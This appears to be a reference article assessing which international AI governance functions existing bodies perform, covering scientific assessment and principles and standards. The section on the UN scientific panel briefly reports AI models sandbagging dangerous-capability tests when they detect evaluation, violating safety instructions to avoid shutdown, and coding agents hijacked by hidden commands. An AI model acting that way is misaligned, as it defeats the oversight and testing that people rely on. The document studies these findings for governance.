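# Which international AI governance functions existing bodies perform, and which none performs

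## The functions, the bodies and what counts as a gap

International AI governance is the rules, institutions and working arrangements through which governments, companies and international organizations try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it is recent. The OECD, an organization of mostly high-income countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Work sped up after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments have since created a G7 code of conduct for developers, a series of AI summits, a Council of Europe treaty, a network of public testing institutes, a UN scientific panel and, in July 2026, a new intergovernmental organization in Shanghai.

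*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier mapping by Geith and colleagues, who coded more than a hundred institutions and found them only weakly differentiated by function. Because many of them do much the same things, some functions may still go unperformed, and counting institutions would not reveal those gaps.

Analysing governance by function means starting with a task and then identifying who performs it. A function is a task at international level, such as setting standards or checking compliance, regardless of which body carries it out. A mandate is what a body's founding treaty, statute or member decisions authorize it to do. A search by mandate finds nearly every organization working on AI, but a search by task shows that several write principles and that it is hard to find one that carries out inspections.

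This unevenness arises partly because governments can sign a set of principles with little effort, whereas monitoring requires them to admit outsiders, disclose secrets and pay for staff. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, also noted in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that no UN entity covers AI comprehensively because each has a specialized mandate and deals with equally specialized ministries. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with the technology, that spending cuts worsen the problem, and that consensus rules push negotiations towards the weakest terms everyone will accept. An organization can still hold a conference on AI under these constraints, but they make it harder to run an inspectorate or a desk staffed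 at night.

### The bodies and what they may decide

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new AI organizations, distinguishes formal organizations with a founding document, treaty bodies that mainly serve one agreement, and informal groupings of states. All three exist in AI governance, and a body's form limits what it can decide.

The OECD is a formal organization with 38 member states. Its council can adopt decisions that bind members, but its AI Principles are a recommendation, a political commitment that non-members can also make. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate group of governments that said they shared democratic values, and its working groups wrote expert reports. In 2024 its members merged it into the OECD's work on AI, bringing some non-OECD countries, including India and Brazil, into that work.

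The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN specialized agency. Nearly every state belongs to it, and companies can join its technical work. Its radio regulations bind states, but its technical recommendations, including those on AI, become binding only when a government writes them into law.

The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, are national standards organizations, one per country, so neither body is intergovernmental. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists their joint subcommittee on AI first among the likely standard-setters, before the AI safety institutes and a proposed new UN-style organization. Members vote on drafts, and the resulting standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

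The network of AI safety institutes links government institutes that test advanced AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems at or near the frontier. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have since renamed it. The founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The network is not based on a treaty. Its members can agree on joint tests and publish methods, but they cannot bind each other or a company. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions on breadth of membership and gave the network the lowest score.

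The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, can make recommendations to them but can rarely bind them. In 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts serve in a personal capacity and write assessments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other participants. Neither can order a state or a developer to do anything. UNESCO is a specialized UN agency with its own near-universal membership, and its 2021 recommendation is also non-binding.

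The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies plus the European Union. Its Hiroshima Process of 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, negotiated a treaty on AI that binds the states that ratify it, including those outside Europe.

The newest arrival is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and it has its seat in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system and names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders. A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues had given the proposal one point out of five for formal machinery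 (a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules, a defined membership) and noted that who pays and who decides was undefined. The signing supplied an agreement and a list of members. It takes more than that to know what the organization may decide. (The G7 process gets three points on the same scale, which seems generous for a group with neither a charter nor a permanent secretariat.)

### Eight functions in 2023

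The most useful early attempt to match bodies with tasks is *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by eleven researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It starts from three problems: some benefits of AI will not reach poorer countries without help, some harms cross borders, and competition tempts states to regulate too little. It considers what an international institution might do about each problem and identifies eight functions, four concerned with research and the spread of technology and four with rules and enforcement. It then lists the existing efforts under each function as of July 2023.

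| Function | What it covers | Existing efforts in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | Studying dangerous or unreliable behaviour in AI systems and ways to reduce it | (blank) |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | A shared understanding of what advanced AI brings and how to limit the harm | OECD, GPAI, G7, ITU |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | (blank) |
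| Distribute and enable access to AI | Access to systems, plus education, infrastructure and support for local industry | (blank) |
| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines for how to develop, deploy and regulate AI | ISO/IEC |
| Support implementation of standards | Help in applying those guidelines | (blank) |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | (blank) |
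| Control AI inputs | Managing or monitoring models, data and compute (the chips and processing that train and run AI) | Semiconductor export controls |

Five of the eight rows are blank, and one row lists four of the bodies. Ho and colleagues described the OECD's principles and its AI Policy Observatory, the ITU's AI for Good initiative and the reports of a GPAI working group as early efforts at consensus-building. They said ISO/IEC had made a start on standards, alongside lawmaking in the European Union and the Council of Europe, but they saw little implementation support, oversight or certification anywhere.

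A blank in the table means only that Ho and colleagues had no body to list. This is weaker evidence of a gap than a systematic search would provide, because their taxonomy was non-exhaustive and they referred readers elsewhere for a thorough overview of existing bodies. They also thought one blank might soon be filled, since the British government's proposed Foundation Model Taskforce or the United States' proposed Multilateral AI Research Institute could grow into multilateral safety research. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute within months. The table is a starting point because it predates the first AI safety summit and any government's AI safety institute.

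Ho and colleagues also did not think every blank was urgent. Their table rates whether each function would serve four objectives. Monitoring compliance gets a yes only for managing geopolitical risk, a maybe for ensuring safe development and use, and a no for spreading the technology or harmonizing regulation. They reason that rival states may one day sign agreements to restrain themselves and will then want to know whether the others are complying. On this view, a monitor is needed only if there is a commitment to monitor. Jointly building frontier AI gets no more than a maybe for any objective.

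### What a list leaves out

No body coordinates the response to an AI emergency, but the table has no row for this gap because emergency response is not among the eight functions. A reader who took the table as the full inventory could miss it.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023, set out seven functions, the sixth of which was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response. The Advisory Body argued that AI tools spread across borders almost instantly, that they could make it easier to obtain weapons of mass destruction or attack infrastructure, and that nobody could rule out a system escaping control. It divided the seven functions into fifteen subfunctions, one of which, "stabilization and response", covers a collective emergency capacity and off-switches.

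Each subfunction came with an estimate of how long it would take to institutionalize. The estimate was 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, 12 to 24 months for standard-setting, and more than 36 months for enforcement, for stabilization and response, and for monitoring and verification. Counting from December 2023, those last three would take until at least the end of 2026.

Maas and Villalobos also list emergency response, as one of seven models for an international institution. Their list probably differs from Ho and colleagues' because the two had different starting points. Ho and colleagues asked how to spread benefits and prevent harm, whereas emergency response is needed once prevention has failed. Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals from other people and sorted them by analogy with institutions in other fields, some of which handle crises.

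A list of functions can include emergency response and still leave it out of the labels. In the figure that summarizes the interim report's functions, the sixth is labelled "Reporting and peer review", and the final report of 2024 uses the same label in its version. Emergency response appears in neither figure.

In *AI Global Governance*, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) objected that the Advisory Body's interim report held up existing institutions as examples without asking how well they work. They examined seventeen mechanisms and sorted them by the main function each could serve for AI. Seven fell under accountability, more than under any other heading, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the dispute settlement system of the World Trade Organization. Only two of the seventeen, the UK AI Safety Institute and the OECD's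 AI Policy Observatory, were set up for AI, and neither was listed under accountability.

### Three other ways of looking for gaps

The most reassuring account is the UN's own inventory, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). It was written by an inter-agency group of more than 40 UN entities, led jointly by the ITU and UNESCO, and draws on a survey sent to 57 entities in February 2024. Of these, 44 answered, reporting 50 documents on AI governance between them. The group sorted institutional functions under five headings: scientific consensus; consensus-building and norm-setting; regulatory coordination, monitoring and enforcement; development needs such as capacity-building; and coordination within the UN system. It concluded that no single approach suits all of these functions and that the entities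 surveyed had already tested the critical ones, including monitoring and accountability.

The functions are "tested" in the sense that UN organizations have long experience of auditing and monitoring in civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy. That experience is valuable, but it has not led to the inspection of any AI system. The inter-agency group itself cautioned that those models concern specific subjects, while AI is decentralized. Organizations were also describing their own contributions in the survey. This method will find contributions, but it is a poor way to identify a function that none of them performs.

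The Advisory Body used the same inventory in its final report and came away less satisfied. It counted 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, of which 23 are binding, and a further 29 documents that deal specifically with AI, of which none is. The law with force was written for other things, and what the UN has written about AI has no force. The report organizes its diagnosis around three kinds of gap:

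- Representation gaps concern who takes part. The Advisory Body compared the parties to seven initiatives outside the UN and found that most of the world's states belonged to none of them.
- Coordination gaps concern whether the efforts fit together. Standards organizations, research initiatives and capacity-building programmes have no global mechanism for working with one another, and UN agencies have responded to AI piecemeal, without an overall strategy.
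- Implementation gaps concern what happens after the signing: follow-up, accountability, and money, since no dedicated fund for AI capacity-building exists.

These three faults apply to the field as a whole rather than to particular functions. A task can suffer from all three even if some body performs it imperfectly, and a task that nobody performs is not listed separately. The Advisory Body did consider the harder functions of monitoring, verification, emergency response and enforcement, but it reported feedback that these would first need international treaty obligations and that the case for setting them up had not yet been made. It recommended instead that states voluntarily share information about significant AI incidents within a regular policy dialogue. The harder functions were left off the near-term agenda because respondents thought them premature, so the gap remains.

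The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of AI risks, asked the question most directly. Its online table, *Global Governance of AI*, divides an international regime into seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. The institute derived these blocks from comparisons with international regimes for other problems. For each block, it grades existing initiatives against a set of criteria as sufficient, insufficient or nonexistent. In the version online in June 2026, two blocks, compliance mechanisms and emergency response, had no initiatives to grade.

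An advocacy group has an interest in finding gaps, and the table's text still calls the UN scientific panel forthcoming, although the General Assembly created it in 2025, so some entries are older than the date suggests. The verdict also gives no credit for partial measures, such as the incident-sharing that the Advisory Body proposed, which might have some value if states adopted it. But the method allowed for the possibility that no body performs a function, and that was the finding for those two blocks. Three years earlier, Ho and colleagues had also found no body performing compliance functions.

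### Four tests and three ratings

The white paper counted activity, the Advisory Body looked for faults in the system, and the Future of Life Institute graded initiatives against criteria. With such different yardsticks, "there is a gap" can mean almost anything. The ratings used from here on rest on four tests, which are this reference's own:

- Mandate: does a founding treaty, a statute or a decision of the members authorize some body to do the task for AI?
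- Reach: do the states with the leading developers take part? At present that means the United States and China above all.
- Product: does the body deliver regularly, whether the output is a report, a standard, a test result or an inspection?
- Leverage: can the body demand the information or action that the task requires, from states or from companies?

A function counts as performed if one body, or several together, pass all four tests. It counts as partly performed if there is a regular international product but the mandate, reach or leverage falls short. It counts as not performed if there is no regular international product, however strong the mandate. A gap is a function that is not performed, or the missing part of one that is partly performed.

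Leverage is the test most open to objection. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cannot compel anyone to hand over data, yet few people would say that it fails to assess climate science. But AI is harder to assess without that power. Maas and Villalobos cite an argument by Bak-Coleman and others that climate researchers work with rich data and well-understood mechanisms, whereas researchers studying digital technologies often have restricted access to data. A handful of companies hold much of the relevant evidence on advanced AI, so a scientific panel on AI needs some leverage, though less than an inspectorate does.

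A function counts as a gap if no existing body performs it, whether or not anyone should. For example, an international project to build frontier AI counts as a gap, even though a government may reasonably think the world is better off without one.

Control of inputs is not performed as an international function, although the 2023 table appears to show otherwise. The table's entry refers to export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to block sales to China of certain AI chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. These controls have no international mandate, since each government acts under its own law. The nearest international arrangement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates some forty states' lists of goods with both civilian and military uses, but leaves every licensing decision to the individual state. The controls also fail on reach, because China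 is their target and has no part in running them. Their regular products are licences and control lists, but national ministries issue these. The controls do have leverage, since refusing a licence stops a shipment, which is more than the OECD, the ITU or the network of AI safety institutes can do to any company. But the three governments hold all of that power, and they can tighten or relax the controls without asking anyone else.

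## Assessing what AI can do and what risks it carries

Scientific assessment means collecting the research on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, and stating how well the evidence supports each conclusion. In 2023, Ho and colleagues saw only early efforts at this. Regular assessments now come from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, and the OECD. The three differ in who picks the experts and who can change the text. These differences matter because a government that distrusts the procedure can dismiss the findings.

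### From appointment to publication

The UN has the most formal procedure for choosing experts. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

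The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that the United States also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine, which abstained, saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian nominee's links to state institutions. The British representative supported the Panel but urged its members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

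The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. A team of more than thirty writes it under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has final responsibility for the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts of the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Senior researchers, companies, civil society organizations and an advisory panel then reviewed a consolidated draft. The panel had one nominee from each of 29 governments, the UN, the OECD and the EU (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The 29 included China but not the United States. The nominees gave technical feedback, and the writers decided what to do with it.

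The OECD relies on its permanent staff and invited expert groups, rather than a single panel, to write papers on particular questions. A committee of member governments often has to approve these papers before publication. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory publishes national policies and data online. Since the 2024 merger with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the OECD's programme has also included the work of GPAI's expert groups.

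Governments thus have some control over what the OECD publishes and none over the wording of the other two reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its text based on a "broad consensus" among its members, none of whom had to endorse every point. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. The UN Panel's experts avoid that negotiation, but governments can more easily disown text they never approved.

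All three producers rely mostly on other people's research. The UN Panel's terms limit it to analysing existing research, though it may consult outside experts informally. Bengio's team also synthesises existing research. The OECD gathers some evidence itself, including a review of disinformation strategies in 23 countries and a database of AI incidents.

The UN Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. It first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would come out in 2027. The Safety Report came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) appeared between the two editions, in October, and a second update followed in November. The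 OECD publishes papers throughout the year.

### What the UN Panel found

The central finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The Panel treats such scores with caution because a model may have memorized the answers during training, and a test can no longer rank the leading models once they all score near the maximum. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may then deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities.

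The Panel also found that a few companies in two countries do most AI development. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models and Chinese institutions 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms built 91% of the notable models, so they make most decisions about safeguards and release. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

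The Panel reported that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Attackers who hid commands in documents or code hijacked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. The Panel concluded that the institutions that oversee AI were built for software with a human in the loop and do not fit systems that can cause loss without human involvement.

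Much of the report concerns more ordinary harms. Developers can make a model up to 51% more persuasive by training it further after the initial stage, and its false claims persuade people about as well as its true ones. AI systems serve most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The benefits of AI depend on local conditions. AI screening for diabetic eye disease has reached more than 600,000 people in India and saved many from blindness, but it worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified.

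The Panel could not say whether time saved on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, or what will happen to jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel interprets this difference as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions, which is plausible, though two countries provide limited evidence.

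The Panel also could not say how far AI makes it easier for non-state groups to build biological weapons. Studies suggest that less expertise is needed than before, but the size of the danger and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. Nobody measures the environmental impact of AI over its full life cycle in a standard way. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument but found little evidence on whether any of them works, so governments have little basis for choosing which ones to copy. The Panel did not assess military AI because the General Assembly excluded it from its remit.

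### Where the reports agree and differ

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The Panel did not narrow its scope, so its report and the Safety Report both cover cyberattacks, biological misuse, loss of control, manipulation and jobs. The two reports agree on most of these. Both describe pre-release testing as increasingly unreliable, because models can distinguish tests from real use, and company safety measures as largely voluntary.

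The OECD mainly supplies evidence for the two main reports rather than competing with them. The International AI Safety Report uses OECD research to build scenarios of AI progress, and the UN Panel's report draws on OECD evidence about market concentration in AI infrastructure and national responses to disinformation. The OECD's contribution is useful but hard to see, because a minister who reads only those two reports will encounter its findings under another body's name.

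The reports differ more in emphasis than in their conclusions. Both use "evidence dilemma" to describe governments having to decide before the science is settled. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed. The UN Panel emphasizes the danger of waiting. Governments weighing a costly new rule could draw different lessons from the two accounts, and the evidence in the reports does not show which account is right.

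They also seem to disagree about what AI agents can do. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July, the UN Panel published a chart with a scale of up to four hours. The difference is probably due to the required success rate. The chart uses a measure called the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. It is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. "Reliably" implies a much higher success rate. A reader who didn't know this would conclude from the two numbers that agents had improved about eightfold in five months.

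### No right to developers' data

None of the three producers can require a developer to hand over anything. The General Assembly's resolution provides for members, meetings, a secretariat and voluntary donations, but does not require companies or states to supply information. The Safety Report's reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct errors and choose which results to share, so they can withhold unwelcome ones.

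According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard, and concludes that assurance of AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

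Outside researchers lack data they need to answer specific questions about AI models. For example, they can train a classifier, a small program that sorts inputs into categories, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, only the developer can give them access to that activity. Data on biological risk is also limited. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The published reports seldom contain enough detail for an outside scientist to tell how close the results came to ruling it out.

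Giving the UN Panel a legal right to such data would create problems. Its members come from rival states, including two each from the United States and China, and detailed results on weapons-related abilities are themselves dangerous, so developers would have a fair reason to refuse. A more workable arrangement might let a government institute test the model under secure conditions and share its conclusions with the scientific panels, without the dangerous details. This would still require someone to have a right of access, which international assessors lack.

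### A chart overtaken before publication

Three producers now assess AI, but a published assessment can still lag behind the latest measurements. The Panel's chart of METR's time horizons, adapted from the research group Epoch AI, has a scale marked up to four hours. On 8 May 2026, while the Panel was still working and more than seven weeks before it published the chart, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least two doublings above the chart's highest mark.

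The delay probably arose because forty people working through a three-month process could not keep reopening finished charts. Printing time does not explain it, because the Panel's references include a news report from June and Anthropic's own technical report on the same model. The newer estimate is itself uncertain, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Panel's account of current capability was out of date on the day of release, but its broader conclusion about the direction of progress held, since it had warned that agents would soon handle tasks that take days.

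An annual report will keep having this problem. The Panel estimates that these task lengths double every four to seven months, which would make them three to eight times as long after a year. The next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Thematic briefs could cover developments between annual reports if the Panel writes them quickly, much as the Safety Report's team did with its two updates in 2025. A yearly report is probably frequent enough for subjects that change more slowly, such as languages or the concentration of computing power.

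### Duplication or cross-checking

Several overlapping reports look wasteful because they draw on the same small group of specialists and compete for the attention of the same officials. Money is also limited, and the UN Panel's secretariat says it could not have worked without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and one private fund. Having several reports also lets a government quote whichever one suits it.

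The Safety Report and the UN Panel's report share people and sources, which weakens the usual reply that independent reports check one another. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Two other Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. A fourth, Balaraman Ravindran, co-wrote the November update by Bengio, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as did Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its most important claims, including the one about developers' goodwill, so it would have been more likely to repeat a mistake in them than to catch it.

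The reply is stronger against the charge of political bias. The UN Panel includes Chinese, Russian, American and Iranian members, who had to broadly agree on its text. Governments will find it harder to dismiss a view of testing and control as one bloc's opinion when this group reaches much the same view as a team with a secretariat in Britain and Canada. So there is a case for keeping both reports, but it rests more on trust than on error-checking. Better error-checking would require separate authors and, above all, separate data.

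### Rating

| Test | UN Panel | *International AI Safety Report* | OECD, including GPAI's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution, open to review in the session that begins in 2027 | Request from governments at the 2023 summit | Decisions of member governments |
| Reach | American and Chinese experts serve, but the US government voted against the appointments | China nominated an adviser, the United States did not | The United States is a member, China is not |
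| Product | Annual report, with optional briefs | Two editions and two updates since January 2025 | Papers through the year and a standing observatory |
| Leverage | No right to developers' data | No right to developers' data | No right to developers' data |

Existing bodies partly perform assessment. They have a mandate to assess AI and they produce assessments. Their reach is limited because none of the three bodies has the active support of both the American and Chinese governments, and they have no leverage over developers. They still need access to the evidence that developers hold and the participation of the US government, since most of those developers work in the United States.

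## Writing principles and technical standards

The scientific reports describe what AI can do but don't prescribe how developers and users should behave. International bodies do that in three kinds of document. Political principles state aims that governments support, treaties bind the states that ratify them, and technical standards set out procedures or measurements that an organization can follow. All three exist for AI, and they offer plenty of guidance to a bank or hospital that uses AI but much less to a company training a frontier model.

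### Principles, and a treaty not yet in force

The OECD adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019 and revised them on 3 May 2024 to cover the risks of generative AI. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the Recommendation commits 194 member states to human rights, transparency, fairness and human oversight, and UNESCO has worked with nearly 60 countries to put it into practice. The 194 include the United States, but its commitment is weaker because it was outside UNESCO when the Recommendation passed, rejoined in 2023, and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026.

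Neither text is binding, but Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argue in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that such texts influence states by setting expectations, and that states can use them to try out commitments before accepting legal obligations. Their example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when the UN adopted it in 1948. Something similar has happened on a small scale with AI, where the Council of Europe's treaty takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD.

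Governments can agree on principles partly because each can read its own meaning into them. Wallach and colleagues point out that the Beijing AI Principles use "harmony" where similar documents use "human rights". Such differences may cause no trouble inside one country, but they can lead to disputes once a product crosses a border. Principles also give engineers little to measure. A developer who wants to make a model fair still has to decide whom it should be fair to, in which languages and by what test.

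The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is meant to be binding. The Council's members negotiated it for two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so.

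The convention is therefore not in force. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in October 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 February 2027.

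The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) notes that, under the general law of treaties, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the convention's purpose even before they ratify it. It also reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the current situation "expressive hard law", meaning that the convention is binding in form but so far mostly symbolic in function. Ratification often requires parliamentary approval and new domestic rules, which may explain part of the delay. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it, though it could not punish anyone.

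Even in force, the convention would leave states a lot of freedom in how they regulate private developers. Under Article 3, a state must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of the European Union, 2024). For other private activity, it must address the risks but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the convention's effect. The convention would therefore affect the leading American developers mainly if the United States ratified it and chose strict measures.

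### The life of one standard

Technical standards come closer to specifying what an organization should do. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, first met in April 2018. An American body runs its secretariat, and a Chinese expert leads one of its working groups. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. ISO credits the subcommittee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals. They cover topics such as vocabulary, data quality, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

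The ITU's technical arm has concentrated on AI in telecommunications. Its Y.3172 standard defines data formats and control points for using machine learning in 5G networks, and its F.781.2 standard specifies tests for medical software that uses AI.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard from SC 42, describes how an organization should manage its AI work. Its history shows how slowly the process runs. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, the work began in October 2019, when SC 42 met in Tokyo and set up an advisory group on a management standard for AI. SC 42 approved a study justifying the project in April 2020. In October 2020 it approved the project plan and assigned the drafting to its working group on foundational standards.

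Drafting then follows a fixed sequence. Experts write a working text, which becomes a committee draft. National standards organizations comment on it, and the working group must respond to each comment. Countries then vote on a revised text, the draft international standard, with one vote each. Under the rules at the time, a draft passed if two-thirds of the voting committee members were in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes were against. Handling comments took enough effort that SC 42 set up a separate group in autumn 2022 to organize its experts' work on them.

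ISO and IEC published 42001 in 2023, four years after the Tokyo meeting. SC 42 had approved the project plan two years before ChatGPT came out, so it could not have planned the standard with today's chatbots in mind. This did less damage than one might expect, because the standard covers an organization's procedures and contains little about any particular technology. It requires defined roles, processes for handling risk, and continuous improvement at each stage of AI development.

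A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors examine the company's documents, interview staff and check whether people follow the procedures. A national accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent. ISO/IEC 42006 is the standard for auditors of AI management. SC 42 put it to a proposal ballot in autumn 2022, and it was published in 2025. Roberts and Ziosi cite Infosys in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025 among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies were adopting that standard before the rules for its auditors were ready.

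An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an accredited outsider found a working management system in the part of the company that the audit covered. A buyer can reasonably infer that someone is responsible for AI risks and that the company records and reviews its decisions. But the auditors do not test whether a model can resist shutdown, break into a network or help someone make a weapon, and the standard sets no level of danger above which a company must withhold a model. A company could follow its procedures, accept a large risk and keep its certificate. Verification would require independent evidence that a developer keeps a specific commitment, which certification does not provide.

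Developers update their models so often that a certificate for the model itself could be out of date soon after an auditor issues it. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed therefore preferred to certify organizations. A certificate for an organization lasts longer, but the public learns less about the model from it.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards have the most force when a government refers to them in legislation, which also saves officials from writing technical rules themselves. The EU's AI Act works this way. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for it, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. A company can choose another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough, so most companies will probably use the standards.

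Some of these European standards come directly from ISO/IEC. Roberts and Ziosi report that in other areas, European assessors found the international standards inadequate for the AI Act. A company selling worldwide may therefore face a voluntary international standard and a stricter European one on the same subject. The EU decides which one matters in its market, regardless of how many countries voted for the international standard.

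A large buyer can also make a standard compulsory for its suppliers, as when a government department requires a certificate in a tender or a retailer requires one in its contracts. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI as it has elsewhere. In some industries a few big customers can dictate terms, but general-purpose models have few sellers and customers spread across the economy, so a hospital that needs a leading model has little power to insist on a certificate.

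Trade rules add weaker pressure to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A country that departs from an ISO/IEC standard on AI may therefore have to justify the departure to its trading partners. The agreement makes an exception where the international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety, and countries have used this exception enough that national rules diverge.

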